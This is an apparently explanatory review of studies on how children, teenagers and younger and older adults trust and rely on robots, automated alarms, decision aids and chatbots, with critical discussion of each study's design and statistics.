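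Whether the partner was a robot or a person made no overall difference at any age. Children gave up sooner on a partner that boasted of misleading them. Adults recognised the malice but kept following that partner about as much as the others. Children aged six and seven also forgave a robot more readily than a woman when each apologised. This finding is exploratory, but it is relevant to chatbots, which often apologise when a user corrects them.

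The adults were not obviously wrong to keep following the partner. Nobody could know the made-up names, so the partner's suggestion was the only information they had. After seven rounds the partner had been right four times, or 57% of the time. Someone who assumed that its reliability was constant would give each of the other two names only about a 21% chance and should follow the partner to the end, while someone who thought it had changed should stop. The children were quicker to act as if it had changed, which happened to be correct in this game. If the same number of mistakes had been scattered at random, the adults' approach would have earned more correct answers.

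The two age groups also played under different conditions. An experimenter guided each child through the game on a video call with a parent present, while the adults played unsupervised. Flanagan and colleagues checked that the adults were paying attention, but the adults may still have cared less about the result than the children did.

### How both results can hold

The two experiments tested different abilities, as the table shows.

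| | Line test | Word game |
|---|---|---|
| Ages of children | 7–9 | 4–7 |
| Machine advisers | Three robots in the room | One robot on video |
| Could participants work out the answer? | Yes, by looking | No |
| Advisers' record | Wrong on 12 of 18 rounds | Right four times, then wrong four times |
| How participants learned of mistakes | From their own eyes | From a buzzer after each mistake |

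Adults in the line test could see the answer, so the robots could influence them mainly through social pressure, and adults seem to feel little of that from small robots. In the word game, adults needed information and their partner had a good record, so relying on that robot is consistent with ignoring the robots in the line test. Children who gave in to three robots about a line might also have stopped relying on a single robot after hearing the buzzer a few times.

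The number of robots could matter a great deal. Suppose a girl who gets such lines right 87% of the time thinks that each robot gets them right 80% of the time, and that a mistake is equally likely to fall on either wrong line. If one robot disagrees with her, her answer still has about a 60% chance of being right, and she should keep it. If three robots independently choose the same other line, their answer has about a 97% chance of being right, and she should switch.

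Some of the children may therefore have been treating the robots' answers as evidence rather than giving in to pressure. Children who worked alone got about one line in eight wrong, although Vollmer and colleagues assume that the right answer was obvious. Hofmans and van den Bos list copying a majority among the simple rules that adolescents and adults also use with their peers.

In the experiment, software on a single laptop controlled all three robots, and copies of one program tend to make the same errors. Their agreement should therefore count for little more than one robot's answer. Adults may understand this better than eight-year-olds, but the researchers did not ask either group how well they thought the robots could see.

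### The missing ages

Neither experiment included anyone between 10 and 17, and most other studies of trust in robots skip these ages too. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which the average age was about eight. It excluded studies that tested only teenagers, but there seem to have been few of these, since only four of the 100 papers read in full were rejected for this reason.

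Stower and colleagues separated social trust, such as willingness to tell a robot a secret, from trust in its competence. They mostly compared more human-like robots with more machine-like ones. Human-like features had no clear effect on social trust, and they lowered trust in competence in one analysis but not in another.

Stower and colleagues also report that younger children trusted robots' competence more, but they warn that the effect was tiny and may be spurious. They analysed the gap in trust between more and less human-like robots, so the result can't directly show whether trust itself falls with age.

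The individual studies were also too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect on trust in competence, a two-group study would have needed about 558 children per group. Studies of this kind averaged 40 children in total, which gave them about an 11% chance. If children do become more resistant to groups of robots as they grow up, there is no good evidence about whether this happens at 10, 14 or 18.

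### Teenagers and web pages

There is more evidence about how teenagers judge websites. Websites resemble chatbots more than robots do, because websites and chatbots both present written claims that a reader can check or accept without checking.

Before their teens, children seem to notice careless presentation on a web page more than problems with its content. In *Epistemic vigilance online*, Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020) gave 48 children aged 8 to 10 pairs of web pages on the same topics. One page in each pair had three obvious typing mistakes, factual mistakes or exaggerations. The children then answered questions on which the two pages disagreed. They favoured the accurate page only when the other had typing mistakes. Even children who could identify the page with factual errors did not reliably avoid its answers.

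Brown and Gummerum (2025), in *Trust issues*, adapted the task for 375 young people in England. The younger group had 153 members aged 11 to 16 (mean 13.7), and the older group had 222 aged 16 to 20 (mean 18). Participants read pairs of pages about octopus intelligence and antibiotic resistance. One page in each pair contained four errors, either typos or errors of meaning. Participants then answered four questions per pair using only these pages, which they could reread. They scored a point for each answer taken from the accurate page, so choosing between the pages at random would give an average score of 2 out of 4.

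Only the older group did better than chance, and only on errors of meaning. Their average was then 2.36, or 2.58 if they had first practised telling real headlines from fake ones, so even they took only about 60% of their answers from the accurate page. The practice made no significant difference overall.

Both groups had difficulty spotting the errors. When asked to click on them, 60% of the younger participants who had not done the headline practice found no errors of meaning, compared with 42% of the older ones. The younger group was better at finding typing errors but still chose the accurate page no more often than chance.

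Brown and Gummerum suggest that older teenagers are better at comparing what they read with what they already know. They may also know more. Many of the older group were university students, who had taken more years of science lessons and passed entrance exams, whereas the younger group came from two secondary schools. The younger group read slightly simpler pages, but this may not have made up for the difference in schooling.

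Participants also explained how they had chosen between the pages. More than 60% did not mention accuracy, and many mentioned layout, colour, pictures or a "professional" look. Those who did mention accuracy chose the accurate page more often. They gave these explanations after searching for errors, so some may have invented reasons for choices they had made out of convenience.

Young people may not check websites the way they say they do. Miriam Metzger and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 people aged 11 to 18 and showed them a hoax website. Older participants reported using more analytic ways of judging credibility, according to Cision's *Age and thinking style affect how young people evaluate online information*. But Brown and Gummerum cite earlier research in which young people described careful methods of checking and then went by what looked or felt right. Adults can be misled by appearances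 too. In another study Brown and Gummerum cite, 83 of 125 students failed to recognise a satirical news article as satire.

Such cues are even less useful with a chatbot. Its answers rarely contain typing errors and look much the same whether they are right or wrong, so a reader has to judge the content.

### A developmental account of misinformation

Ma, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the impact of misinformation on adolescents*, argue that rapid social, emotional and cognitive changes make adolescents more vulnerable to false information than adults in some ways and more resilient in others. To study this on social media, they propose a Bayesian model, in which people revise their beliefs by combining what they already think with new information.

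Leiden University's *How adolescents can become resilient to digital misinformation* (2025) reports that teenagers care more than adults about the opinions of friends and influencers and react more strongly to emotional messages. They are also more drawn to positive content, which may protect them from frightening rumours but make them more likely to believe a cheerful, useless health tip. Because their critical thinking is still developing, they rely more on familiarity, so a claim they have seen several times can seem true. Their sensitivity to friends' opinions can also help them if those friends care about accuracy.

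This paper proposes research more than it reports findings, and it notes that most studies of susceptibility to misinformation have tested adults. Parts of it don't apply well to automated advice. A chatbot's answer about photosynthesis, for example, has no likes and doesn't come from an admired influencer. Familiarity is more relevant. A 15-year-old might get a wrong date from a chatbot, then see it in a friend's essay and again in a group chat, without realising that both friends had asked the same chatbot and that, as with the three robots, this was one opinion repeated.

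Understanding other people's thoughts and intentions also seems to help. In *The role of theory of mind, group norms and intentionality*, adolescents who were better at this were less likely to believe a false claim after learning that it was definitely false. This skill may be less useful with a machine, because most of a machine's mistakes have no motive behind them.

Teenagers also rely more on evidence as they get older when they judge other people. Ma, Westhoff and van Duijvenvoorde (2022), in *Uncertainty about others’ trustworthiness increases during adolescence and guides social information sampling*, tested 157 people aged 10 to 24, who could gather information about a peer before deciding whether to trust them. Between the ages of 10 and 16, participants relied less on their initial beliefs and more on what they had found out. If teenagers judge machines the same way, a 16-year-old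 should be quicker than a 10-year-old to revise a first impression of a chatbot when evidence contradicts it.

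## Younger and older adults using imperfect automated aids

Someone choosing between two web pages only has to read and judge, while people who supervise automation usually have another task to do at the same time, and the automation is nearly always right. Human-factors researchers have studied how age affects this work mainly by comparing adults of about 20 with adults over 60. These studies leave out teenagers, but they show what happens when memory and attention, which mature by the late teens, begin to decline.

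### What supervising a machine demands

In *Understanding human management of automation errors* (2013), McBride, Rogers and Fisk divide handling a machine's mistakes into detecting, understanding and correcting them. For example, a phone app might remind a woman to take a pill that she took early, before going out. She has to realise that the reminder is wrong, work out that she never recorded the earlier pill, and skip the dose. If the app fails to remind her when a pill is due, she has to notice the problem without a prompt.

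Checking an imperfect aid takes divided attention, because people use the aid to free themselves for another task, and every check interrupts that task. It also takes working memory. Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, says people use it to compare their own decision with the aid's and to keep track of when the aid has failed before. Working memory declines markedly after about 60. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, notes that older people also do worse on tests of divided attention, task switching and mental speed.

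If checking an automated aid's advice takes older adults more effort, they might check less and follow the aid more. But some researchers have suggested that people become less willing to use new technology as they age, in which case older adults would tend to ignore the aid. Experiments have produced results of both kinds.

### False alarms and misses

An alarm can err by going off when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance in the narrow sense mentioned earlier, which is not acting while it is silent. People who leave the building when a smoke detector goes off are complying with it, and people who go to bed without checking for smoke are relying on it.

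False alarms and misses should affect these responses differently. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, people will stop leaving the building, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If it once stayed silent during a kitchen fire, they will still leave when it sounds, but they may start checking the cooker at night.

Sanchez describes a 2003 experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which participants flew a simulated drone, searching for targets while an alarm helped them watch for system failures. When the alarm was right 67% of the time and all its errors were false alarms, they caught fewer failures than people who had no alarm. When all its errors were misses, they caught more of the failures but found fewer targets, probably because they kept looking at the gauges.

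Drivers seem to learn these differences too, though the results conflict. In a 2001 simulator experiment by Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin, people whose collision warning was prone to false alarms drove faster than people whose warning was prone to misses, and the gap widened during the session. The faster drivers had perhaps learned that their system would not miss much. Maltz and Shinar found instead that false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily.

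Sanchez points out that the cry-wolf effect appears mostly when participants cannot check whether an alarm is true. When they can, they tend to spend more time checking instead of ignoring the alarm. An experiment that offers no way to check can therefore make cautious participants seem dismissive of alarms.

### A harvester and some deer

Sanchez designed an experiment in which participants could check the automated aid, but doing so was inconvenient. Sixty students aged 18 to 24 and 60 people aged 65 to 75 spent an hour operating a simulated combine harvester. Sanchez excluded one additional older participant who fell asleep. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) later published the work as a journal article, *Understanding reliance on automation*.

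Participants used the arrow keys to stop a drifting square from reaching the edge of a box. They also had to press a key to avoid deer, but they could see the field only while holding down the space bar, which disabled the other keys. An automated alarm warned them of deer. Sanchez told them it was "very reliable, but not perfect", and it was right in 229 of the 240 fifteen-second periods, or 95.4%.

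The alarm made ten false alarms and one miss for half the participants, and ten misses and one false alarm for the other half. Participants lost an acre of crop each time they hit a deer or swerved because of a false alarm. They lost another acre for every 15 cumulative seconds that the square spent at the edge during the session.

Sanchez counted a look at the field as a failure to rely on the alarm, whether the alarm was sounding or silent. Most alarm researchers define reliance more narrowly. The table shows how the students' looking changed when the errors were spread over the whole hour. The percentages are approximate because they come from Sanchez's fitted trend lines, with ten students in each row.

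| Main type of error | False alarms | Silent periods with a deer | Looked during an alarm, start and end of hour | Looked during silence, start and end of hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10 of 60 alarms | 1 of 180 | 99%, 83% | 96%, 31% |
| Misses | 1 of 51 alarms | 10 of 189 | 92%, 12% | 83%, 65% |

At first, nearly everyone checked both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. By the end, students whose aid had given false alarms mostly checked alarms, while those whose aid had produced misses mostly checked during silence. Students learned to trust silence faster than they learned to trust alarms. The false-alarm group's checks during silence fell steeply in the first half hour, but the miss group kept checking alarms for about half an hour before largely stopping. Sanchez suggests that people are slower to trust alarms because alarms are so noticeable.

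The students' habits also made sense given the possible losses. A look lasted 0.87 seconds on average. Even if the square had been at the edge during every look, checking all 60 alarms in the false-alarm group would have meant losing about three and a half acres, while obeying the ten false ones would have meant losing ten. Checking all 180 silences could have meant losing up to about ten acres to save one deer.

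Older adults looked at the field more often than the students did during alarms, and about as often when the alarm was silent. They also took longer to adjust their checking to the type of error they encountered. Yet on the questionnaire they reported more trust in the alarm than the students did and gave higher estimates of its reliability.

Sanchez attributes the older adults' higher ratings to how much the aid helped them. They found the two tasks harder to combine and did worse than the students at both, so a reliable alarm helped them more. Their extra checking is harder to judge because the age difference came from two groups combined. Checking was sensible for participants who had experienced false alarms but mostly wasted for those who had experienced misses.

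The timing of the alarm's errors affected older adults' ratings more than students'. Older adults rated the alarm's reliability and their trust in it higher than students did when the errors came early or throughout the hour, but not when they all came in the second half. Students' estimates of reliability did not depend on the timing. Older adults may have judged the alarm mainly by its recent performance, perhaps because they found a long record of successes and failures hard to keep in mind. Both age groups underestimated its reliability.

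In a separate experiment, Sanchez gave the same task to 20 men aged 19 to 29 who had driven tractors and combine harvesters. They checked alarms more than students without that experience, although the two groups did not differ in trust. Experience with the job therefore increased checking, as did being about 50 years older. The older participants in the main experiment had no such experience, so it cannot explain their behaviour, although a lifetime of using other machines might.

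### Luggage screening and workload

Older adults in the harvester study used an aid cautiously and still benefited from it. In *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability* (McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003), they did not seem to benefit at all. Forty-five young and 45 elderly adults searched X-ray images of luggage, some with an automated aid and others without. The aid flagged 90% of the bags it should have flagged and 25% of those it should not have.

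Participants with such an aid should treat its two messages differently. If 10 of every 100 bags contained a knife, the aid would flag nine of them and about 22 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. About 98% of the bags it did not flag would contain no knife. If half the bags contained knives instead, nearly four in five flags would be right.

The aid improved sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, only for younger participants. Its own *d′* was about 1.96, so anyone with a lower *d′* could have improved by copying it. Both age groups thought it was about equally reliable, so a difference in belief does not explain why only the younger group improved. McCarley and colleagues suggest that older participants made too little use of its recommendations.

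That is probably the best explanation, but the aided and unaided participants were different people, and each group had fewer than 45. A gain can be significant in one small group and not in another even when the true gains are similar. Older adults may also have followed the aid often but on the wrong bags, which would leave their sensitivity unchanged.

Workload could explain why younger and older adults differ in some tasks and not in others. In an experiment that preceded their 2013 article, McBride, Rogers and Fisk gave both groups an aid that was right 70% of the time, at three levels of workload. Workload changed how much the younger adults complied with the aid, but not the older adults. Perhaps younger people adjust their use of an aid as they get busier, while older people find even the lightest workload demanding enough that they settle on one way of using it. A reliability of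 70% is also borderline, because it is roughly the level an aid has to exceed before people will depend on it.

Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers (2004) compared aids that were right 100%, 80% and 60% of the time. With the 60% aid, older adults did worse on the other task they were doing at the same time. They also rated the 60% aid lower than the 80% aid, possibly because the drop in reliability gave them more extra work, while younger adults rated the two about the same.

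People may lose more trust over whichever kind of error makes more work for them. In Sanchez's harvester experiment, misses lowered trust more than false alarms did. Johnson's thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), reports the opposite. Sanchez's participants had to keep looking at the field to catch misses, while Johnson's needed an extra step to check a false alarm. Johnson found no age difference in trust, but older adults relied on the aid more, which Johnson attributes to their finding the work more demanding.

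Even behaviour does not always differ with age. Vallance (2003), in *The Effect of Age and Advice Accuracy on Compliance with Decision Support*, found that people complied less when advice was less accurate, and that younger and older adults did not differ in this.

### Does working memory explain over-reliance?

The clearest case of over-reliance in older adults comes from a 2005 experiment by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa, which Leidheiser describes. Participants managed medication with help from an imperfect aid. Older adults relied on it more than younger adults did, but Ho and colleagues could not establish why. The task made heavy demands on working memory, so Leidheiser tested whether reducing those demands would reduce the age difference.

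Forty-six undergraduates and 44 people aged 65 to 75 had to quickly find the closest pair of opposing units on a military map. They also watched for a call sign in a panel that changed every five seconds. A table beside the map, which came in two versions, helped with the main task. The information version listed all nine possible pairs with their distances, in no useful order. The decision version listed only the three closest pairs, with the closest at the top.

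Each person did 160 trials, and the table was wrong on 32 of them. Leidheiser measured complacency by comparing accuracy when the table was right with accuracy when it was wrong. Someone who always copied the table would do much better when it was right, while someone who checked the map would do about equally well either way. Participants also took a test of working memory capacity.

Leidheiser expected older adults to be more complacent than students, especially with the long, unsorted list. The two age groups did not differ significantly with either version, and working memory capacity did not predict complacency. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate one.

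Younger and older adults were both more complacent with the short, sorted list, although it left them more spare memory capacity. They evidently did not use that capacity for checking, perhaps because a ranked answer at the top of a short list looks final.

The complacency measure may partly reflect poor eyesight or slow searching, because a person who looks at the map carefully but misjudges the distances will also do badly when the table is wrong. Both problems are more common at 70 than at 20, yet Leidheiser found no age difference, so the older adults were probably checking at least as much as the students.

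### Adjusting to an aid's failures

If older adults are slower to learn what an aid gets wrong, their trust should also change more slowly after it fails. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* supports this for cars. Average trust did not differ significantly between younger and older adults, but younger adults lowered their trust more when the car's automation failed. The researchers suggest that older adults may be more complacent. This contradicts the 2004 experiment, in which older adults' ratings were more sensitive to an aid's reliability. The result is also based on ratings, which were a poor guide to who was checking in the harvester study.

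People can adjust their behaviour without changing their opinion of a machine. In *Automation in the Home*, Sanchez, Calcaterra and Tran (2005) watched people cook with a memory aid that displayed how much of each ingredient they had added. Participants did not know that a person in another room was counting. The display lagged by about 15 seconds and became less accurate when people moved their hands quickly.

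Younger adults mostly used the display afterwards, to confirm that they had followed the recipe. Many older adults used it while cooking, to keep track of where they were. Some worked around its delay by adding half of one ingredient and starting on another while the display caught up. These were early observations from a study planned for only 24 people, but they make it hard to believe that older adults generally cannot adapt to a machine's faults.

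Results from one kind of machine may not carry over to another. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, found that trust among young adults, military personnel and older adults varied with what the automation was for, how reliable it was and how much of the task it did. They warn that earlier findings may not apply to consumer technology. *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments* found that automation in office work affected mental workload in much the same way at different ages, and that younger adults viewed it more favourably. In the harvester, older adults gave the higher ratings.

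Whether older adults rely on an aid too much or too little may depend on what they would have to do without it. In the medication task they would have had to keep several facts in mind at once, and they relied on the aid too much. When screening luggage they could look at the picture and decide for themselves, and they seem to have used the aid too little. In the harvester they looked for themselves because a glance was enough to settle the matter.

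This explanation fits those three results, but nobody designed an experiment to test it. Leidheiser's findings count somewhat against it, because older adults were no more complacent than students even when the aid left most of the mental work to them.

### Counterarguments from a language model

Alarms, tables and the advisers in most experiments on advice give no reasons, whereas a language model can generate arguments for its advice and replies to a user's objections. The meta-analysis of advice-taking described earlier, which found no effect of age across adult samples, covered only numerical estimates.

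Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested how people respond to counterarguments from a large language model. They recruited 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Participants considered two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one other. In the footbridge version, a person has to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

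Participants rated on a six-point scale how appropriate the sacrifice was. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers had prepared the arguments in advance, so everyone who took the same side saw the same text.

| | Students who changed sides | Older adults who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
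| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in changing sides narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). Older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch problem, but not in the footbridge one. Their odds of changing sides in the switch problem were about twice the students' odds, but Tamura and colleagues calculated that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about three and a half times. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that older adults are easier to persuade.

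Older adults had been more confident than students in their first judgements. Confident people were less likely to change sides in the switch problem, so confidence alone would have made older adults less likely than students to change sides. Among older adults, those with lower scores on tests of reasoning and memory were more likely to change sides in the footbridge problem. These scores made no difference to older adults in the switch problem or to students in either problem. Tamura and colleagues suggest that the lower-scoring older adults used the argument to avoid some difficult thinking, which psychologists call cognitive offloading.

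Questionnaire scores for trust in AI did not differ significantly between the age groups, but 84% of the students had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older adults. Neither trust nor prior use predicted who changed sides. However, only 18 of the 130 participants were students who had never used a language model or older adults who had, so the study had little chance of separating the effect of experience from the effect of age.

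These results also cannot show which group used the model's arguments better, because neither problem has an agreed right answer. Someone who changes sides after a good argument may have learned something. Some people may also have felt pressure to reconsider, because an experimenter reminded each person of their first answer before showing them the case against it.

The experiment also had no group that judged the problems twice without seeing a counterargument. Some people would probably have crossed the middle of the scale on their second rating anyway, especially if their first was close to it. If older adults' ratings vary more from one occasion to the next, that alone could produce part of the age difference.

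## Children and adolescents given wrong answers by chatbots

Testing whether young people accept a chatbot's mistakes requires questions with an agreed right answer, which the trolley problem lacks. Researchers have put such questions to schoolchildren in a few small studies, but none of these studies gave the same chatbot answers to adults.

### Maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers attached

The most direct test was an online experiment in Estonia, reported by Puppart and Aru (2025) in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They invited 72 schools to send their final-year pupils, and ten schools took part. After excluding six people who had rushed, they analysed 36 pupils, 25 of them female. All were 18 or 19, with a mean age of 18.06, so the results describe young adults still at school.

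Each pupil worked through eight puzzles from a maths competition for seventh- and eighth-graders. A screenshot below each puzzle showed ChatGPT's worked answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Puppart and Aru chose wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. Pupils then said whether they would use the recommendation. Those who accepted it had nothing more to solve for that puzzle, while those who rejected it chose from four other answers. Pupils had no time limit, and the prize draw was open to everyone who took part, so nobody earned more by being right.

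In one puzzle, Emma, Ivi, Rita and Siiri are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, in some order. Siiri's age plus Emma's is divisible by 5, and so is Siiri's age plus Rita's. The task is to find the sum of Siiri's and Ivi's ages. Siiri must be 12, because 12 + 3 = 15 and 12 + 8 = 20, so Ivi is 14 and the answer is 26. ChatGPT said that Siiri was 14 and that one of the other girls was 6, which is not one of the listed ages. Twenty-one of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In another puzzle, ChatGPT's working included an object that weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 pupils accepted that.

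Overall, pupils adopted 52.1% of ChatGPT's wrong answers and 71.5% of its right ones. The gap of about 19 percentage points suggests they had some ability to tell the answers apart, though all but two accepted at least one wrong answer. Pupils never gave an answer before seeing ChatGPT's, so some who adopted a right answer may have solved the puzzle themselves.

The puzzles were also hard for these pupils, even though the competition was for younger ones. In the 69 cases where pupils rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Many of the pupils who accepted a wrong answer therefore probably had no better answer of their own, so taking ChatGPT's was reasonable if they expected it to be right more often than not.

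Before the puzzles, 19 of the pupils read a text explaining that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text. The explanation also described the system's limitations, with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it. The other 17 read only a general introduction. On average, pupils took 4.3 minutes to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the introduction.

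| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers adopted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Gap between the two | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The drop in wrong answers adopted, a quarter of a standard deviation, was not statistically significant. The drop in right answers adopted was significant and larger, at 0.78 standard deviations. Pupils who had read the full text were, if anything, worse at telling good advice from bad.

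The simplest explanation seems to be that the text made pupils warier of ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because warier pupils should have accepted fewer wrong answers as well. But they did accept fewer, by about 7 points, and with groups this small the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more.

Pupils who took longer to decide about ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and Puppart and Aru take this as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. However, pupils who took longer over its right answers also rejected more of those.

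### Vague answers in a science task

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) studied how pupils deal with chatbot answers that contain no mistakes but explain very little. They had 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 use ChatGPT 3.5 at school to work on six science problems each.

Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Some prompts were precise and gave the chatbot enough context, and others were vague. Pupils judged whether the prompt was good, then used it or wrote their own. They rated every answer and finished by explaining the science in their own words, in up to three sentences.

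The researchers judged 84% of the answers to precise prompts to be clear and explanatory, compared with 31% of the answers to vague prompts and 39% of the answers to prompts the pupils wrote. Pupils could barely tell the precise prompts from the vague ones. They used 85% of the prompts they had judged good and 76% of those they had judged poor.

A pupil could use a poor prompt without being careless, because it was already written, an adult had supplied it, and the pupil could ask again if the answer disappointed. But pupils sent only 22 follow-up questions across 378 attempts at a problem, and 49 of the 63 pupils sent none.

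Abdelghani and colleagues also report that pupils rated 71.4% of the poor answers and 75.9% of the good ones as useful. This is weaker evidence than it looks that pupils couldn't tell them apart, because the researchers counted the top two of three ratings as "useful". The middle rating said that an answer was general or incomplete and did not fully help, which is a fair description of a vague answer. A pupil who gave every good answer the top rating and every vague answer the middle one would have been counted as finding all of them useful, even though she had told them apart.

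Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging both prompts and answers. Pupils who said they knew more about a topic were worse at judging answers about it. Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that subject knowledge did not protect pupils, but they only asked pupils how confident they were and did not test their knowledge. The result may mean that overconfident pupils are poor judges of a chatbot, which would fit the evidence on metacognition. Pupils who said they planned and checked their own learning more were better at judging prompts.

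### Younger children

Some much younger children seem harder to mislead. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, built a biology game for 12 children aged 8 to 10. Each child made a judgement from a knowledge card, then received a partly wrong suggestion from an AI character and chose to accept it, question it or look for more evidence. Of the nine children whose choice the researchers recorded, one accepted the suggestion, five questioned it and three looked for evidence.

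The game made doubt easy, since two of its three options expressed doubt, the clues were on the same screen, and every child had already formed an opinion. The researchers also made the character friendly for some children and plainer for others, but with four children per version, the differences they saw are weak evidence of an effect.

An early workshop with older children found much more acceptance of wrong answers. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. Three of the answers were wrong, and the girls called these correct in 59% of their judgements. They were impressed by numbered steps, precise dates, and working that looked like real multiplication, although ChatGPT's product of two five-digit numbers was about a thousand times too small.

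In one of the two groups of girls, a few started doing the multiplication by hand and others followed, and only 36% of the group accepted the product. In the other group, hardly anyone tried this, and 67% accepted the product. The study was exploratory and the groups had 14 and 12 members, but it suggests that friends can spread the habit of checking answers as well as the habit of copying them.

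Only one of these studies compared ages. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, an undated student poster by Bakhtiari and Girouard, covers 149 of a planned 288 children aged 7 to 14. The children looked at statements from two chatbots, two doctors or two other adults, and said which of the pair had made an error. Older children found the error more often.

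The errors were grammatical, so older children may have done better because they read better. Bakhtiari and Girouard give one overall result for all three kinds of speaker, so it is unclear whether age mattered as much for chatbots as for doctors. In Brown and Gummerum's study, younger teenagers were better than older ones at finding typing errors but not errors of meaning, and a chatbot's mistakes are nearly always errors of meaning.

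### What young people report about trust

EU Kids Online (2026), a European research network, surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. In six of the countries, it asked children who had used generative AI in the past month why they used it. On average, 12% ticked "because I trust generative AI more than other sources". The figure was 2% in Croatia and 23% in Switzerland.

The share who gave trust as a reason did not rise or fall steadily with age. It was 13% at ages 9–10, 8% at 11–12, 10% at 13–14 and 13% at 15–16. These figures do not support EU Kids Online's statement that the persuasive power of these systems is especially evident among younger children. In the interviews, a 17-year-old in Austria said that "ChatGPT always provides correct answers". A 13-year-old in Britain said it was right most of the time, and that she worked things out herself when it wasn't.

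Saving time was a far more common reason, and the share of users who gave it rose with age, from 18% of those aged 9–10 to 51% of those aged 15–16. A 16-year-old may copy a chatbot's answer to finish her homework, whatever she thinks of its accuracy. Reliance could therefore increase through the teens without any change in trust.

Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy the same questions. About 32% of the adolescents often used AI for school or work, compared with 17% of the parents, and 15% of the adolescents often thought it gave better advice than their family, compared with 4% of the parents.

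Piombo and colleagues also write that adolescents were more likely than parents to trust the accuracy of AI's information, but their table does not support this. About 21% of each group often thought the information was accurate, and 52% of adolescents thought so at least sometimes, compared with 63% of parents. The adolescents' answers were more spread out, with more of them rarely trusting the information and a few more trusting it very often. The statistical test the researchers used detects any difference in the pattern of answers, so its result can be significant even when neither group is more trusting overall.

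Younger adults are not reliably more trusting than older adults either. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Generation Z, the youngest adults, rated a simulated language model as less trustworthy, while Generation X, now roughly 46 to 61, rated it as more trustworthy. The researchers suggest that younger adults have used AI more and may know more about its mistakes. But trust did not simply rise with age, as Baby Boomers, who are older still, also rated the model's answers as less accurate.

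### Why these answers predict behaviour poorly

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 410 people answered general-knowledge questions, saw advice labelled as a language model's, and could then change their answers. People who took more of the advice also reported more trust in the model, both on that task (a correlation of 0.58) and in general (0.41). They gave these ratings at the end, so some may have based them on how often they had followed the advice.

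Taking more advice did not make participants more accurate. The advice was right about 62% of the time, as were their own first answers. When the two disagreed, participants switched 58% of the time, and their final answers were right 63% of the time, about the same as their first answers. Participants with higher trust tended to take more advice, but on average participants could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

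*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason found much the same pattern in doctors.

Another problem with self-rated AI literacy is that people can be wrong about what they know. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 152 secondary-school pupils in Shanghai, with an average age of 16, who had all used a chatbot. Self-rated AI literacy was almost unrelated to trust, with a correlation of 0.10 (plausible range about −0.06 to 0.26).

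The researchers then interviewed 15 of the pupils. Most said they understood AI fairly well, but when asked how it worked they could say little more than that it can chat or answer questions. If many pupils overrate themselves, the literacy score partly measures confidence and will poorly predict who can spot a mistake. Similarly, in the Estonian experiment, pupils who had read the full text rated themselves as better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but were no better at rejecting its wrong answers.

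*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) asked children about their understanding of chatbots and also tested it. Its questionnaire included the statement "I understand what makes a chatbot trustworthy" and a question about whether AI always verifies information before generating an answer. A child could agree with the statement and still get the question wrong.

The interviews in Shanghai suggest another reason why trust and behaviour do not always match. Fourteen of the 15 pupils had received bad answers, including invented references, yet few had stopped using chatbots. Many blamed their own wording and rephrased the question. Pupils who blame themselves for a bad answer have no reason to think less of the chatbot, even after repeated mistakes.

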